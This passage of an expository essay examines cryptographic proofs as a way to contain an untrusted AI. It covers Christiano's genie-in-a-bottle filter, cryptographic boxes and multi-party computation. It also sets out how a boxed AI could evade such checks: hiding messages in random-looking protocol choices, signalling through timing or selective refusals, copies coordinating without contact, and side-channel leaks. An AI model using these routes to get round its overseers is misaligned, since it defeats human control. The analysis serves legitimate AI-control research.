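Proofs of knowledge solve the password problem from the first section. Alice can prove that she knows her secret without sending it, so Bob cannot impersonate her afterwards. Similarly, someone who had factored a bank's RSA number could prove that to the bank without revealing the factors.

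### The direction of protection

It may seem that zero knowledge would also make an untrusted AI safe to listen to, since its messages would convey only that the claim is true. The argument against this has three premises:

1. Zero knowledge describes the honest prover, which follows the protocol and makes its random choices as instructed. Goldreich and colleagues call it "a property of the predetermined prover". The definition allows for a verifier that cheats, but not for a prover that does.
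2. Soundness covers every possible prover, but it only limits the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim.
3. An untrusted AI may depart from the protocol in ways that the verifier does not check.

An AI's messages can therefore pass every check in a sound, zero-knowledge protocol and still contain something intended to influence whoever reads them.

In the graph protocol, a dishonest prover can hide a message in its choice of *H*. An honest prover picks *H* at random, but the verifier only checks that *H* is a copy of the right graph. A graph with 20 points and no symmetries has about 2.4 quintillion differently labelled copies, so the prover can send 61 bits in each round, enough for 12 letters. Forty rounds give 480 letters, roughly a short paragraph. If the prover knows σ, it can still answer every question correctly. If it encrypts its message first, its choices can look random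 to anyone without the key.

Now suppose that no person sees the transcript. A program on an isolated computer acts as the verifier, deletes the messages and reports one bit, accept or reject. The AI can no longer send 480 letters. It will almost certainly get "reject" if its claim is false, but it can get either result if the claim is true, since it can always fail on purpose.

This is a strong safeguard, but it doesn't depend on zero knowledge. The AI could send the relabelling itself, and the program could check it, delete it and report the same bit. Goldreich and colleagues note in a related technical remark that if the prover sends an ordinary witness for a true claim, the verifier's output is always 1. That output is trivial to simulate, although simulating the messages the verifier received is probably impossible.

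Even this safeguard has gaps. An AI that chooses whether to prove each of 100 true claims can send 100 bits. It can also signal by delaying its answers, unless the program releases every result at a fixed time. And one bit is not enough when the user needs the answer itself, such as the dairy's route. Other protocols try to limit the prover's choice among correct answers.

Zero knowledge can protect readers from an AI if trusted software takes the role of the prover. The AI gives this software a witness, and the software checks it and then runs the protocol with its own random choices. Because the software is an honest prover, no efficient reader can tell from its messages which witness the AI supplied. Readers can check the claim themselves, so they need to trust the software only to keep the AI's choices out of the messages. If the software just reported that the witness was valid, they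 would also have to trust its check.

### Proofs about secret models and secret proofs

Zero knowledge serves its intended purpose when the prover has a secret worth protecting, as AI developers usually do, because they want to keep their models' weights (the internal numbers) private. A developer could publish a commitment to the weights and then prove that the committed model reaches a stated score on a public test. The MIT slides give the general form of such a claim, which is that a public program, run on data that only the prover can read, produced a stated output. Soundness protects the customer from a lying developer, while zero knowledge keeps the weights hidden from the customer. Neither property protects anyone from the content of the model's answers. A developer can also prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, though this takes a lot of computation for large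 models.

A mathematician may also want to prove that a theorem is true without showing the proof. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) discusses zero-knowledge evidence that someone has a proof in a given logical system. This is possible because a program can check a formal proof quickly, so the claim that a theorem has a formal proof of at most a stated length is in NP, with the proof as its witness.

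In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University presented zkPi, which does this for theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in mathlib, a much larger library of mathematics, taking at most 4.5 minutes each. The US National Security Agency gave the paper its annual award for cybersecurity research, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*. One use of zkPi is to show that secret software meets a public standard when the proof would reveal how the software works. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, describes a related system for the kinds of logical formulas that engineers use to check the safety of programs.

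zkPi uses hand-built circuits that leave out some of Lean's features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, tried two other approaches in a project at MIT. For µLean, they wrote a small proof checker for a simplified language. For macroLean, they ran an existing checker for the full Lean language inside a virtual machine that can prove it ran a program correctly. They tested both on three simple theorems. These are the results for the theorem that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* for all natural numbers:

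| Method | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean alone, with the proof visible | – | 2.6 milliseconds | 61 KB |
| µLean, zero-knowledge | 67 seconds | 576 milliseconds | 3.5 MB |
| macroLean, not zero-knowledge | 120 seconds | 135 milliseconds | 5.6 MB |
| macroLean, zero-knowledge | 957 seconds | 276 milliseconds | 4 KB |

Making the zero-knowledge proof with macroLean took 16 minutes, about 370,000 times as long as checking the theorem directly. Most of that time went on a final step that does not take longer as the original proof grows, so it would account for a smaller share of the time for longer proofs. µLean was faster on these theorems, but it could not produce a zero-knowledge proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. Even checking the zero-knowledge proofs takes longer than running Lean on the originals, so the main reason to use either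 system is secrecy.

All of these Lean systems produce arguments, so a prover that broke the underlying cryptography could forge a proof. A prover could also exploit a mistake in the checking program. This happened after Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography without revealing the algorithm. Wang and colleagues report that the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's code and used them to make a valid proof that it had an even more efficient algorithm, although it had no such algorithm.

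OpenAI could have used a system like these in October 2026, when it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof secret while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. If OpenAI had a complete formal proof, it could in principle convince outsiders of this without releasing a page. But the committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. For that, the committee would only need to run the formal proof through Lean and confirm that the theorem was stated correctly.

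## Taking away the prover's choice of answer

Most provable theorems have many proofs, and a checker such as Lean accepts all of them. A prover that can choose between 2<sup>*k*</sup> acceptable answers controls *k* bits of what the reader receives. In the dairy example, a million valid routes give the planner about 20 bits. A number with ten different prime factors has only one factorisation, but the prover still controls almost 22 bits if the verifier lets it list the primes in any order.

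These bits matter because they let the prover pick a rare, dangerous answer. Suppose a million molecules meet the written requirements for a drug, and one of them is poisonous in a way the requirements don't cover. A molecule picked at random would be the poisonous one with probability one in a million, but a hostile prover that knows which one it is can pick it every time.

Nobody knows how many bits are safe. In *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, Lysandre Terrisse (2023) judged that 65,536 bits, or 8,192 characters of text, was far more than a superintelligence would need to talk someone into releasing it. In 2010 Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI alignment researcher, tried to remove the prover's choice of answer entirely.

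### The genie in the bottle

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) imagines a genie more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined. The genie wants to destroy civilisation, but it is kept in a bottle and can speak only through an automatic filter. The bottle's owner can either destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. The genie wants to be released even more than it wants to harm us, and the owner can summon as many new genies as necessary.

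The owner wants something that a program can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then an open problem. Christiano's filter checks the proof, discards it and reports only whether it was valid. It withholds the proof because even a valid one might contain a threat, just as a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. The filter accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports when the ten minutes end, so the genie cannot signal by answering early or late. The owner releases the genie after a "yes" and destroys it after a "no".

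By asking enough questions, the owner can work out a whole proof:

1. Ask a genie for a proof that is one bit long, ask a new genie for one that is two bits long, and continue until the filter reports "yes".
2. Ask a new genie for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the filter reports "no", the first bit must be 1.
3. Find each remaining bit in the same way, using a new genie for each question.

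If the genies are honest, the result is the shortest proof they can find, or the alphabetically first one if several are equally short. Getting a proof of *n* bits takes about 2*n* questions.

For example, suppose the shortest valid proofs are 0110, 1010 and 1011. This is what happens if the genies are honest, and if they would rather the owner received 1011:

| Step | Honest genies | Genies that prefer 1011 |
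|---|---|---|
| Length 1, 2 or 3? | No | No |
| Length 4? | Yes | Yes |
| First bit | Begins with 0? Yes | Begins with 0? No (a lie) |
| Second bit | Begins with 00? No | Begins with 10? Yes |
| Third bit | Begins with 010? No | Begins with 100? No |
| Fourth bit | Is it 0110? Yes | Is it 1010? No (a lie) |
| Result | 0110 | 1011 |

Both results are valid proofs. But to produce 1011, two genies had to withhold proofs that would have earned their release, and the owner destroyed both genies. Christiano argued that no genie would make that sacrifice.

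Even if he was right, the method protects the owner only if dangerous answers are rare. Christiano imagines a world where almost every cure for cancer also wipes out humanity. The first cure in alphabetical order would then probably be deadly, even though no genie chose it.

### A faster search

With this method, a trillion-bit proof would take two trillion questions, or about 38 million years at ten minutes each. Christiano also described a version that needs only about 80 questions.

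The owner first finds the length by binary search, asking whether there is a proof of at most half a trillion bits and then halving the remaining range with each question. This takes 40 questions, because 2<sup>40</sup> is slightly more than a trillion.

Next, the owner adds random constraints. For example, the owner picks a random set of positions in the proof and tosses a coin to decide whether the number of 1s in those positions must be odd or even. Any particular proof satisfies this constraint with probability 1/2. If there are *N* valid proofs, then on average *N*/2<sup>*k*</sup> of them satisfy *k* such constraints, so with a million proofs, about 20 constraints bring the average down to one. The owner does not know *N*, but can find the right number of constraints with a second binary search, which takes about 40 more questions.

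Once only one proof satisfies all the constraints, the filter can safely release the last genie's whole message, because no other message would pass. If two proofs remain, the owner can draw new constraints. The method produces a random proof instead of the first in alphabetical order, which works just as well here. It adapts a technique that Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1986.

This version also depends on honest answers. If the genies falsely deny having solutions and the search stops 30 constraints too early, about a billion proofs will still pass. The last genie can then convey 30 bits of information by choosing among them.

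### Why the genies might lie

The filter checks every "yes" but cannot check a "no", because a genie can withhold a proof it has. A commenter, apophenia, pointed out under Christiano's post that this lets the AI choose some of the bits it outputs. The scheme therefore works only if every genie wants to say "yes" whenever it can.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, objected that the genies could cooperate without communicating. His objection relies on a puzzle about rational choice. Suppose you and an exact copy of you sit in separate rooms. Each of you can either take $1,000 or have the experimenter give the other $1 million. Taking the money leaves you $1,000 richer whatever your copy does. But your copy reasons as you do, so if you take the $1,000 you will probably both get $1,000, and if you don't you will probably both get $1 million. Philosophers disagree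 about which choice is rational. Under Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, you should treat your decision as also determining your copy's, and so pass up the $1,000.

Yudkowsky added that the genies would not need to have similar goals. Another commenter, nshepperd, imagined genies that want paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons. They could withhold every proof except one that would lead to the release of a new genie, which would make some of each. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formally models cooperation between agents who have different values and no contact. The agents have to arrive at the same compromise even though each is unsure what the others value.

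Christiano replied that a genie facing destruction had nothing to gain from such a deal. Suppose release is worth 1 to a genie, destruction is worth 0, and a successful takeover of the world adds *T* whether or not the genie survives. A genie that sacrifices itself for the takeover gets *T* instead of 1, so this is worthwhile only if *T* is greater than 1. Christiano had assumed it was not. He suggested building an AI that cares only about whether someone presses a reward button before a punishment button.

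In 2012 Wei Dai, another writer on decision theory, pointed Christiano to a puzzle from his own *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and the millionth digit of pi determines which of them controls the universe. The winner can make 10<sup>10</sup> of the item it wants, or hand control to the loser, which could make 10<sup>20</sup> of its own. Before they know the digit, both would agree that the winner should hand over control. Once they know it, the winner has nothing to gain by keeping the agreement. Dai asked whether it should keep the agreement anyway, and did not claim to know the answer.

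If the answer is yes, a genie might commit itself to a joint plan before it knows whether it will have to give up its release. Suppose that 80 honest genies would all earn their release, but that a takeover requires two of them to withhold proofs. Before a genie sees its question, it can expect 78/80 + *T* from joining the plan and 1 from being honest. It should join if *T* is more than 1/40, even though the two genies that have to withhold proofs would need *T* to be more than 1 if they decided after seeing their questions.

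The owner can prevent this by making sure *T* is zero, but that is difficult. The commenter jimrandomh suggested that a genie in control of the world might find a way to undo its punishment. Christiano worried that an AI would let someone press the punishment button if it trusted a future AI to press the reward button many times. It might also turn down a reward because it suspected it was in a simulation. Developers today train AI systems instead of writing down the systems' goals, so they cannot guarantee a preference as exact as the one Christiano needed.

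Christiano came to agree with his critics and added a note to the post: "This scheme doesn't work at all." He told Dai that he had not defined the problem precisely enough. Nobody had shown that the genies would coordinate, but the scheme was supposed to be safe against a superintelligence, and nobody could prove that they wouldn't. Coordination is also easier to imagine with real AI systems, since the 80 genies would probably be copies of one model. Formal protocols with several provers usually assume that the provers cannot collude.

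### Questions with one answer

The critics' argument does not apply to questions with only one acceptable answer. Even genies that coordinate perfectly cannot get a different answer past the filter, so they can only choose whether to answer. Steinhardt, another commenter, suggested asking only such questions.

Some questions have only one correct answer. Examples are the prime factors of a number, listed in increasing order, and the number of solutions to a formula or the winner of a game when both sides play perfectly, both of which a prover can establish with the interactive proofs described earlier. In the dairy example, the length of the shortest route is unique, although several routes may have that length. The verifier should release only the answer and discard the proof, because even a unique answer can have many proofs.

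In principle, the verifier can turn any request for a witness into a question with one answer by asking for the first valid witness in alphabetical order. But the verifier then needs evidence that no earlier witness exists. When the commenter Oscar Cunningham suggested asking the genie to prove that its proof was the shortest, Christiano replied that even a very intelligent AI probably couldn't do so.

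*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) proposes using interactive proofs for this. The AI acts as the prover inside a sealed system, and a simple program acts as the verifier and passes on only the result. An interactive proof can show that no witness exists, so the verifier can check a "no" as well as a "yes". The user can then go through Christiano's questions one by one and find the first of the shortest witnesses. A lying AI has almost no chance of changing the result, whatever its goals and however many copies cooperate.

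This makes an honest AI's task much harder. Christiano's genies only had to find the best proof they could, while here the AI has to prove that no better one exists. For a witness of just 100 bits, the obvious method has to cover the same 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities as counting the solutions of a formula with 100 variables. *Pivotal acts* acknowledges that the prover's workload could make the approach useless. Some problems have enough structure to allow a shorter proof, but nobody has a method that works for all of them.

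The AI can also refuse to answer. If the user asks 80 questions in order and sees where the AI stops, there are 81 possible outcomes, so the AI controls about six bits. If the software reports nothing until all 80 proofs have succeeded, there are two outcomes, so the AI controls one bit. But users would probably respond to a refusal by asking something else. By refusing some requests and granting others, the AI could steer them towards a plan it preferred. *Pivotal acts* calls this a potentially fatal problem. One remedy is to choose all the questions in advance, but people may not know what they need to ask until they have seen some answers.

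### Running an AI under encryption

All of these schemes assume that only the filter's report gets out, but a running computer also gives off heat and radio waves, which a superintelligence might find a way to use. Christiano's companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), suggests running the AI under *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

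A simple form of RSA encryption gives an idea of how this is possible. With a small public key, you encrypt a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33. This turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. Someone who sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them and take the remainder again to get 17, which is the encryption of 8, the product of 2 and 4. They have multiplied the original numbers without decrypting either. RSA allows only multiplication, but a fully homomorphic scheme also allows addition, and any program can be built from those two operations. Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009.

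Christiano's container works as follows:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's program and any data it needs, and keep the secret key somewhere else.
2. A computer runs the encrypted program, which produces an encrypted answer. The operators then delete the AI.
3. The computer checks the answer, also under encryption, and the operators decrypt a single bit that tells them whether it passed.
4. If it passed, they decrypt the answer. Otherwise they decrypt nothing more.

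The argument for safety is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the AI could detectably affect its surroundings while it ran. An observer could then tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program of the same size by watching for the effect. But the encryption is secure only if no efficient test can tell the two apart. So if the encryption is secure, the AI cannot have a detectable effect while it runs.

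Christiano originally proposed asking the AI to design a second AI that a program could certify as safe. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that anyone could certify a hostile superintelligence's work before they could build a safe AI directly. Christiano noted that the container also works for any problem with a unique, checkable answer. If a problem has many acceptable answers, the AI can still choose among them, because encryption does not restrict which one it puts in the message that the operators decrypt.

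The operators also have to protect the secret key. Computers that use a key can leak it through radiation, and Christiano suggested that a quantum computer might avoid this. The encryption relies on the assumed hardness of lattice problems, which Anthropic's results of November 2026 have made less certain. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said the results affect BFV and CKKS, two of the more efficient homomorphic schemes. They do not affect GSW, a much slower scheme that uses lattices with less structure. Anthropic's attack is only theoretical. A practical one would invalidate the proof that the AI cannot get out, although the AI would still need some way to exploit the weakness from inside.

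### The cost, and a possible alternative

The most common objection to this container is the extra computation it needs, which estimates put at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal amount. A task that normally takes an hour would take about six weeks at the low end and 114 years at the high end. Specialised chips might reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100 times, but only with several breakthroughs. Even then, a $100 million training run would cost at least $1 billion, which few companies would pay voluntarily.

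Christiano expected the encryption to become much faster over the following decades. Developers could also save money by training the AI normally and encrypting it only when they ask it dangerous questions. But the AI would then run without that protection throughout training, so this makes sense only if they think training is much safer than use.

*A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) proposes replacing homomorphic encryption with *secure multi-party computation*, which two groups of cryptographers developed independently in the 1980s. This method splits the AI's program and data among at least three computers, so that no single computer's part reveals anything. Its security does not depend on any problem being hard to solve.

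To share the number 5, for example, the operators choose a random line that has the value 5 at *x* = 0, such as 5 + 3*x*. They give each of the three computers one of the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. In a finite field, such as the one with 101 numbers used earlier, a single value reveals nothing about the secret, because exactly one line fits that value and each possible secret. Any two values determine the line and therefore the secret.

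Suppose the operators share the number 2 in the same way, using 2 + 4*x*, so that the computers receive 6, 10 and 14. Each computer adds its two values, giving 14, 21 and 28. These lie on the line 7 + 7*x*, whose value at 0 is 7, the sum of the two secrets. If each computer multiplies its two values instead, the results lie on a parabola whose value at 0 is 10, the product of the secrets. The computers have to exchange some messages to turn the parabola back into a line before they continue. They can run any program by repeating these steps.

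Terrisse tested this on the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that can in principle carry out any computation. It ran about three times slower than normal. This is weak evidence of how much a large AI model would slow down, partly because the test kept all three shares on one computer and so avoided the delays of sending messages between separate sites. Terrisse recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart. A message takes at least 3.3 microseconds to travel that far, so a program with a billion multiplications that must happen one after another would be delayed by almost an hour.

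The method replaces a mathematical assumption with the physical assumption that no information leaks between the three computers, since any two of them could together reconstruct everything. Using more computers can protect against larger groups that share information. All the computers also have to follow the protocol, although more complicated versions can tolerate some that don't.

Terrisse's earlier plan, from 2023, used a quantum encryption scheme that was supposed to have perfect secrecy, but Terrisse later found that it leaked information about the program. Even a correct proof of secrecy would not rule out leaks from the hardware. The 2023 post gives the example of the 131-B2, an American encryption machine from the Second World War whose cipher had perfect secrecy. In 1943 a Bell Labs researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked whenever the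 machine encrypted a message, and that he could read the original message from the spikes. Terrisse estimated that even if thousands of cryptographers agreed that a box was secure, a superintelligence would have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw in it.

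## Proofs that rest on unbroken cryptography

Interactive proofs are sound against any prover, but the verifier has to be present to ask questions, and the prover may have to send as much data as an ordinary witness contains. If the witness is the full log of a large computation, that could be terabytes. An argument can establish the same claim with one message of a few hundred bytes, but the verifier has to rely on a hardness assumption.

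### A proof you can spot-check

A reader who checks ten random lines of a million-line proof will almost certainly miss a single wrong line. In a *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP), the prover writes the proof in a redundant form that spreads any error over almost the whole text, so the verifier can catch it by reading a few random places.

For example, take a computation that starts with 1 and repeatedly squares the latest number and adds 1, which gives 1, 2, 5 and 26. We can use the field of 101 numbers again. Let *T* be the polynomial of degree at most 3 with *T*(0) = 1, *T*(1) = 2, *T*(2) = 5 and *T*(3) = 26. Every step is correct if *T*(*X* + 1) − *T*(*X*)² − 1 equals 0 at *X* = 0, 1 and 2, which happens exactly when this expression is a multiple of *Z*(*X*) = *X*(*X* − 1)(*X* − 2). The prover writes out two tables, one with the values of *T* at all 101 points and one with the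 values of the quotient *Q*. The verifier picks a random *x*, reads three entries and checks that

*T*(*x* + 1) − *T*(*x*)² − 1 = *Z*(*x*)*Q*(*x*).

Suppose a prover claims that the last number is 27. At *X* = 2 the left side is 27 − 25 − 1 = 1, while the right side is 0 whatever *Q* is. The two sides are therefore different polynomials of degree at most 6, so they agree at no more than 6 of the 101 points, and the verifier catches the lie at least 94% of the time. With a million steps and a field of about 2<sup>128</sup> elements, the verifier still reads only three entries and misses a lie with probability below one in 10<sup>32</sup>. Similar equations fix the first and last numbers.

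This assumes that the tables hold the values of low-degree polynomials. A dishonest prover could fill them with any numbers, so the verifier has to test that assumption too. This test is the weakest part of many modern systems.

The *PCP theorem*, from the early 1990s, shows that every true claim in NP has a proof, of length polynomial in the claim's length *n*, that a verifier can check by tossing O(log *n*) coins and reading a constant number of bits of the proof. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and it accepts any supposed proof of a false claim with probability at most 1/2.

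### From a long proof to a short message

If the verifier simply asked for the three entries, a dishonest prover could wait for *x*, invent *T*(*x*) and *T*(*x* + 1), and compute the *Q*(*x*) that makes the equation hold. The prover therefore has to fix both tables before it receives *x*, but reading them in full would take the verifier longer than repeating the computation. In 1992 Joe Kilian solved this problem with a *hash tree*.

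The prover hashes every entry in the table, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. To reveal an entry later, it sends the entry along with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. In a table with eight entries, revealing entry 3 takes three hashes, which cover entry 4, entries 1 and 2, and entries 5 to 8. In a table with a billion entries it takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Kilian's protocol has four messages:

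1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and sends it.
2. The prover writes out the PCP and sends the root of its hash tree.
3. The verifier sends the random places it wants to read.
4. The prover reveals those entries with their hashes. The verifier checks the hashes and then checks the entries as it would in any PCP.

To change an entry after seeing the verifier's choice, the prover would need a *collision*, two inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are far more possible tables than 256-bit roots. A prover with unlimited computing power could find them and open each place to whatever value it needed, so Kilian's protocol is only an argument.

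Kilian's protocol still requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had found a way to remove this exchange from protocols in which the verifier sends only random numbers. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the verifier's next message. In 1994, Silvio Micali applied this *Fiat–Shamir transformation* to Kilian's protocol, which produced a single short message that anyone can check at any time. The prover cannot pick convenient places in the table to reveal, because any change to the table changes the root, which in turn changes the places it must reveal.

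Without a live verifier, however, a dishonest prover can make many attempts in private. A one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false proof is small enough if the prover gets only one attempt. But a graphics processor can compute a trillion hashes in minutes, so the prover could keep altering its table until the places to be checked happened to suit it. Designers therefore aim to make an attack take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which they call 128-bit security.

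### SNARKs

A *SNARK* is a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means the prover's message is much shorter than the witness and takes much less time to check than the computation takes to run. "Non-interactive" means the prover sends one message and the verifier sends none. "Of knowledge" means an extractor could obtain a witness from any prover that succeeds. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) traces SNARKs back to Kilian and Micali and notes that they are already widely used in practice. Blockchains use them to check long lists of transactions, and a few groups have made them for the answers of language models.

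The main families rely on different problems:

| Family | What the prover must be unable to do | Setup | Effect of a large quantum computer | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash functions | Find collisions, or steer the questions that the hash produces | Public | No known break | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes |
| Pairings on elliptic curves | Recover a secret multiplier from a point on the curve | Usually needs a secret that someone must destroy | Breaks it | A few hundred bytes |
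| Lattices | Find unusually short vectors in a lattice, usually one with extra structure | Usually public | No known practical break | Tens of kilobytes |

Pairing-based systems get their tiny proofs from a *trusted setup*. Someone picks a secret random number *s*, publishes *s*, *s*², *s*³ and so on in disguised form as points on the curve, and destroys *s*. The prover can combine these points to evaluate its polynomials at *s* without learning *s*. The verifier then checks the equation using a *pairing*, an operation that multiplies two disguised numbers. Anyone who knows *s* can choose false polynomials that agree only at *s*, much as the liar in the sum-check example could when it knew the verifier's random number in advance.

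Groups often run the setup together, so that *s* stays secret as long as one honest member deletes their share. This protects against dishonest members but not against a prover that can recover *s* from the published points. Such a prover would need to recover *s* only once to be able to forge any proof that relied on that setup.

### When the prover is the best cryptanalyst

Cryptographers believe a problem is hard mainly because many capable people have failed to solve it, which is weak evidence about what a more capable prover can do. Several events in 2026 give some idea of how well these hardness assumptions hold up.

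HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 to find an unexploited symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps to recover a key by a factor of 67 million, from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>. The person working with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. The security company Keyfactor reports that HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme.

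The cryptographer Matthew Green observed in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. Experts had evidently not exhausted those tools in two years of review, which is a reason to distrust any assumption that rests on a young and little-studied problem. The attack still takes exponential time, though, and larger keys would restore HAWK's security but reduce the efficiency that made it attractive.

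Steve Weis's factorisation in September of RSA-896, a 270-digit number, is a different kind of evidence, because it relied on adapting existing software to faster chips and did not make factoring fundamentally easier. Security that depends on the size of a number weakens as computation gets cheaper and engineering improves, and AI can speed up both. Designers can allow for this by using larger numbers.

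*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that theorists had used for decades to argue that other problems are hard. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. In the 3SUM problem, the task is to determine whether any three of *n* numbers add up to 0. A simple method takes about *n*² steps, and theorists assumed that no method could reduce the exponent. The paper's method reduces it to 1.9992. With a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before. The exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network fell from 3 to 2.9995. These results have no practical effect on cryptography, but they show that a widely held belief about hardness can be false.

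The lattice attack that Anthropic published in November comes closest to the assumptions behind a proof system. It applies to *structured* lattices, whose extra regularity makes cryptography faster. Two US standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, use them, as do most lattice-based SNARKs. If designers scale up these lattices in a certain way, the attack's running time grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of their size, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. At today's sizes, the attack would need more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards.

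Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that the known attacks on the standards, though impractical, still require much less computation than the new one. But the panel expects researchers to improve the new attack soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

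None of these published results was an attack on a proof system, but there may be unpublished results that matter more. On December 2 the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption, because AI companies had privately reported previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that, according to a US official, the warning was about a different discovery from the lattice papers. The official would not identify the companies, and the NSA did not describe the weaknesses. A joint statement with two other agencies, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Still, a verifier that chooses its assumptions from the public record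 could be relying on one that an AI company already knows to be false.

### Proofs of false statements

A prover may be able to cheat without breaking the underlying hash function or lattice problem if the proof system itself has a weakness.

The usual argument that the Fiat–Shamir transformation is sound treats the hash function as a perfectly random function. A real hash function is a short public program, and theorists had known for years that some protocols become unsound with any real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found the same failure in a standard argument that people had used in practice, one based on the layer-by-layer circuit protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

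Their attack uses a circuit that computes the hash function itself. In a simplified version, the prover claims that a circuit outputs the pair (0, 0). The protocol turns an output (*a*, *b*) into a straight line whose value at *r* is (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*, and compares the claimed output with the true one at a single point *r*, which comes from the hash. The prover supplies a circuit that does the following:

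1. It takes the witness and works out the commitment that the prover will send.
2. It hashes this commitment, as the verifier will, to obtain *r*.
3. It outputs (*r*, *r* − 1).

The line for this output equals (1 − *r*)*r* + *r*(*r* − 1) = 0 at *r*. If *r* is 10, for instance, the circuit outputs (10, 9), and the value is −90 + 90 = 0. The line for the false claim also equals 0 at *r*, so the verifier sees no difference, and the prover can answer every later question honestly.

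Khovratovich and colleagues showed that an attacker can construct such a circuit for every choice of hash function. They also showed how to take any circuit and any desired output and build another circuit that behaves identically but has an accepted proof of that output, even if the output is wrong. To trust a proof, the verifier therefore has to know both what the program computes and that nobody wrote it in a way that defeats the proof system.

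In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the result exciting in theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. That is reassuring if people write the program and the AI only runs it, but an AI that supplies both the program and the proof can supply a contrived program.

One precaution is to choose the hash function after fixing the program, so that the program cannot contain it. This blocks the version above, but Khovratovich and colleagues also describe attacks in which the circuit does not depend on the hash function. Those attacks need either a very deep circuit or additional assumptions. A general proof of safety is also unlikely. For many well-studied interactive proofs, *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* shows that a standard type of security proof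 cannot derive the soundness of Fiat–Shamir from any assumption of the usual testable kind. Designers have to justify its use in other ways, such as analysing particular protocols with particular hash functions.

### The proximity-gap conjectures

Hash-based SNARKs have had a separate problem with the test for low-degree polynomials. A table of such a polynomial's values is a codeword of a *Reed–Solomon code*, a type of error-correcting code. The verifier reads only a small part of each table, so it cannot distinguish a codeword from a table with a single wrong entry. It therefore shows only that the table is close to a codeword, meaning that the two differ in at most a fraction γ of their entries.

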